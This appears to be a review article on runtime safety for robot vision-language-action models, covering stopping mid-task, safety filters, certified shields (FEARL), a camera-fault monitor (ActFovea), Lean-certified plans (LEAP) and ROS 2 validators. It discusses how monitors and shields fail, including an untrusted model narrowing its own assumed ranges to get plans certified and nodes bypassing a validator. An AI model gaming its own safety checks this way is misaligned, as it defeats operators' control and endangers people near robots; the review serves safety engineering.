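In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a robot has to abandon a task halfway. They let an ordinary VLA start a prohibited task in simulation and then handed control to models trained not to do it. Some of these models refused to turn on a stove when they were in control from the start, but always turned it on if they took over midway. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

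Liu and colleagues' method, SAFI, trains the model to stop the arm and keep the gripper as it is. After a takeover, the original model completed the prohibited task in 99.7% of runs, compared with 1.3% for the SAFI-trained model, which had no recorded drops or other physical incidents. But they included only tasks in which a scripted hold had already worked. For those tasks, the script would be a simpler safe controller than a retrained VLA. SAFI's main benefit is that the model recognises the prohibited task from its images.

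Holding still can also be a poor choice. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated an arm that carries a conductive object past the two terminals of a battery. If the object touched both, it would cause a short circuit. They counted a hazard whenever it came within 20 mm of both terminals, and compared four responses to a rejected command. With one of their switching rules, the results over 192 episodes each were:

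| Response to a rejected command | Task success | Episodes with a hazard | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Move away from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Smallest correction (barrier projection) | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| First acceptable command from a list | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

The high intervention rate for holding suggests the arm often got stuck. The object stayed where the filter had stopped it, and the VLA probably kept proposing much the same command. SOTER's condition P2b is meant to prevent this. Moving away solved the problem, while the smaller corrections left the object close to the terminals. These results come from a simulator that gave the filter exact positions, and Cao and colleagues did not prove any of the fallbacks safe.

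### FEARL puts a small network last

Corsi and colleagues' framework, FEARL, splits the robot's controller into two parts. A large model summarises the camera image and the instruction as a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network takes this list, together with readings from trusted sensors, and outputs the action. The small network has only two layers of 32 units, so existing tools can analyse it.

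In the indoor navigation task, the trusted sensor is a lidar with 11 rays that cover the 180 degrees in front of a wheeled robot. The robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward. Five rules prohibit certain actions near obstacles. For example, the robot must not drive forward when the middle rays measure 0.2 metres or less. The small network has to obey the rules for every possible output of the large model, including hallucinations about the scene.

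Before deployment, a tool called ε-ProVe searches for regions of the small network's inputs in which it obeys the rules. In a certified region, the robot executes the network's action directly. Elsewhere, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. Corsi and colleagues tested four versions in simulation:

| Task and large model | Certified share of inputs | Success without / with shield | Violations without / with shield |
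|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% |

The paper describes the loss of performance as small, but with SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model, the success rate fell by almost 12 percentage points even though the shield replaced only 1.13% of actions.

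On a real Stretch 2 robot, the shielded version had no collisions in 18 episodes. Without the shield, 27.8% of episodes ended in a collision. The success rate was 61.1% either way. The shield's result is encouraging, but a robot that collided in 15% of episodes would still have about a 5% chance of completing 18 without a collision.

The certificate is statistical. In the simulated tasks, Corsi and colleagues set the tool to allow violations in at most 0.5% of the certified volume, with 99.99% confidence. The robot could still break a rule more than 0.5% of the time, because it may spend much of its time in a small part of that volume. The shield does not check actions inside the certified volume. With only five simple rules, a developer could close this gap by checking every action, with almost no extra computation.

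The rules themselves leave larger gaps. If obstacles are within 0.2 metres on both the left and the right, the rules prohibit all three actions, and the shield has no permitted action left because the robot has no command for stopping or reversing. The lidar rays are also 18 degrees apart, so at 0.2 metres an obstacle up to about 6 cm wide can fit between two of them, and the lidar could easily miss a chair leg.

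On the real robot, the software treats a missing lidar reading as 3 metres of free space, so a glass door or a sensor fault could look like an open path. The software also averages the last three to five scans, taken about a tenth of a second apart. At the simulated robot's top speed of 0.25 m/s, averaging overstates the distance to an obstacle ahead by 2.5 to 5 cm. FEARL's certificate covers neither problem because it concerns which action the network chooses, not where the robot ends up.

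Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover rules that depend on recognising objects, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table.

### ActFovea compares images with motion

A VLA can also fail because its images are wrong or out of date. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that uses the arm's joint positions and recent commands to predict how the gripper should move in the camera image. If the image doesn't match the prediction, the monitor tries to identify the cause.

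ActFovea tries to repair some faults. If a pattern covers part of the image, it reconstructs the hidden part using the last clean image and has the VLA generate new commands. It then checks the direction, size and smoothness of the resulting motion before the robot executes it. If the camera keeps sending the same image, ActFovea stops the arm and repeats the last gripper command, so the robot keeps holding whatever it was carrying. It may first move the arm back one small step.

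Yu and colleagues tested ActFovea with the vision-language-action model π₀ on 40 simulated tasks, with 2,000 episodes for each condition. A pattern over the images cut the success rate from 93.0% to 49.3%, and ActFovea raised it to 90.3%. ActFovea also raised the success rate from 76.2% to 86.0% when images were delayed, and from 83.1% to 90.1% when commands gradually drifted. Simply querying π₀ for new commands more often worked almost as well against drift, at 89.9%.

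With a frozen image, all 2,000 episodes ended in what Yu and colleagues call timely safe failure. After detecting the fault, the robot executed an average of 2 more actions, compared with 259 when they disabled the stopping mechanism. "Safe failure" means that ActFovea reached its final stopped state within the allowed number of steps, with small enough movements. It does not mean that the arm was clear of obstacles or that its load was secure. A simpler method that held still for 96.55% of its decisions counted as unprotected in every episode because it has no final stopped state.

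The results therefore measure improved reliability against four faults the designers anticipated. Yu and colleagues state that formal guarantees against collisions are outside the scope of their method.

### LEAP checks a plan before the robot moves

*LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write rules for a task instead of motor commands. The rules are in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs mechanically. They state what the task requires, what physics allows and what the robot can do. A solver that uses no language model searches for a motion that satisfies the rules, and a verifier checks the result before the arm moves.

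The verifier takes uncertain quantities as ranges, such as a cup's mass of between 0.32 and 0.40 kg. If two fingers hold the cup by friction, they must satisfy 2μN ≥ mg, where μ is the friction coefficient, N the force of each finger, m the mass and g gravity. The verifier has to allow for the heaviest cup, so with μ = 0.5 each finger must press with at least 3.9 newtons. If every rule holds for all values in the ranges, the plan receives a certificate, which Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, can confirm.

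In one demonstration, a robot arm had to lift a cup and keep it level. The rules permitted several grasps of the empty cup. When Fan and colleagues doubled the assumed mass to account for water, the rules permitted only a grasp from the side. They describe the demonstration as an illustration, because an operator chose some of the grasps and LEAP did not verify the complete movement.

LEAP completed 13 of 15 attempts at three real tasks with balls, a bowl and a plate. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that controlled the arm directly, completed 5. LEAP also correctly predicted whether each of 30 recorded human-operated movements would succeed, while GPT-6 Astra got 2 right. This second comparison is weak because half of the movements succeeded, so always predicting success would have got 15 right.

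LEAP executed only plans that Lean's kernel had certified, and it succeeded in 73.8% of 420 episodes on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark. This was the best result on the benchmark, though about 110 episodes failed, including any in which LEAP found no plan it could certify. A certificate shows that a plan follows the stated rules, but Fan and colleagues emphasise that it doesn't show that the assumed ranges contain the true values, the arm follows its commands accurately, or the rules hold between the checked points.

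LEAP's main weakness as a safety mechanism is that the untrusted model writes the rules. If the model overlooks the lamp's cord, LEAP can certify a plan that pulls the pitcher off the table. When no plan passes, the model may also revise its assumed ranges, and narrower ranges make a plan easier to certify. Wan and colleagues' guarantee doesn't allow this, because the set of permitted actions must not depend on anything the untrusted model supplies. LEAP would come closer to meeting that condition if a person wrote the safety rules and a trusted component set the ranges.

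*GARV* (2026), which checks the routes a robot could take under a high-level plan, has a similar limit. It calls its result a "model-relative certificate" because the proof is only as reliable as the map and rules it uses.

### Which parts of an RTA module these designs have

| | FEARL | ActFovea | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted monitor | Fixed rules on trusted sensor readings | No: hand-tuned scores based on images and joint positions | Exact checks, but of rules an untrusted model wrote |
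| Verified fallback | No: the replacement action obeys the rules, with no proof about the motion | No: the arm holds still | None: the model observes again or revises its rules |
| Switching condition | The input is outside the certified region and the action breaks a rule | The images stay out of date or the risk score is high | A plan without sufficient evidence does not run |
| Deadline for a takeover | No proven limit | A number of steps, used in the tests | None, because nothing switches during a motion |
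| What a proof covers | The small network's choice of action, with a statistical margin | Nothing | The plan's compliance with the stated rules |

None of the three is a complete RTA module. LEAP has the strongest check but the weakest response, since it has no plan for a cup that starts to slip while the arm is moving. ActFovea could signal to a decision module that its camera data are unreliable, but another component would still have to bring the robot to a safe state. FEARL comes closest for a wheeled robot. A developer could add a verified braking controller to it and replace the 0.2-metre threshold with one that accounts for speed and delay.

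### The October 2026 assurance proposal

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes a complete architecture, the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, with a Simplex layer at runtime. The foundation model would help interpret the scene and plan. Its outputs would pass through an explicit description of objects and their relationships, which a monitor could check. If the conditions for trusting the model no longer held, a shield would correct individual actions or a verified safe controller would take over.

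The proposal uses proofs to establish which conditions the monitor must enforce, and tests to help set thresholds that no proof can supply, such as how much uncertainty is acceptable. It states that a threshold found by testing is not a formal guarantee.

The paper reports no experiment with the complete architecture. Its evidence is other researchers' work on individual parts, such as RusTReach, which combines runtime reachability calculations with a learned navigation policy. These examples make the parts plausible but don't show that they work together.

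The scene description is probably the hardest part. The proposal concedes that if the description leaves out a pedestrian, every later step can be formally correct but based on a false account of the scene. Its examples of safe controllers, including emergency braking and hovering, also suit vehicles and drones better than a robot arm carrying a load. The proposal recommends starting with tasks in which a separate tool can check the model's output. It treats verifying general-purpose models as a distant goal that safe deployment should not have to wait for.

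### Wrappers for ROS 2

Developers have begun to put limits on foundation models in ROS 2, but no published package appears to combine a vision-language-action (VLA) model with a verified fallback.

*ROSClaw* (2026) connects language-model agents to ROS 2 robots, including the Unitree Go2 quadruped and the G1 humanoid. A validator checks each request before the agent can use a robot function. It limits speeds on `cmd_vel` and allows only listed topics, services and actions, so the agent cannot avoid the speed limit by using a different topic. A separate emergency stop works regardless of what the agent does.

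This bounds the agent's outputs but does not provide a safe set, so a speed within the limit can still drive the robot into a wall. When the validator blocks a request, it sends the agent a rejection so that the agent can plan again. In the meantime, a robot whose motor driver holds its last command could keep moving. A developer could add Nav2's Collision Monitor between the agent and the motors, and use SROS2 permissions to stop other nodes from bypassing the validator and the monitor.

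There is no agreed place for such limits. *Proposal*, a discussion on the Open Robotics forum, considers placing them in the motor drivers, in a wrapper around the controllers, or in a device outside ROS. One reply recommends testing ways to bypass a safety layer as well as its normal operation.

Another forum post, *QERRA-v2 Classical*, shows why. Its developer built a safety layer for robot behaviour that used signals such as the number of people nearby. The ROS 2 action interface defined these signals, but neither of the two nodes that should have forwarded them did. The physical-safety check worked over an ordinary web connection, but on ROS 2 the software silently skipped it until the developer fixed the fault.
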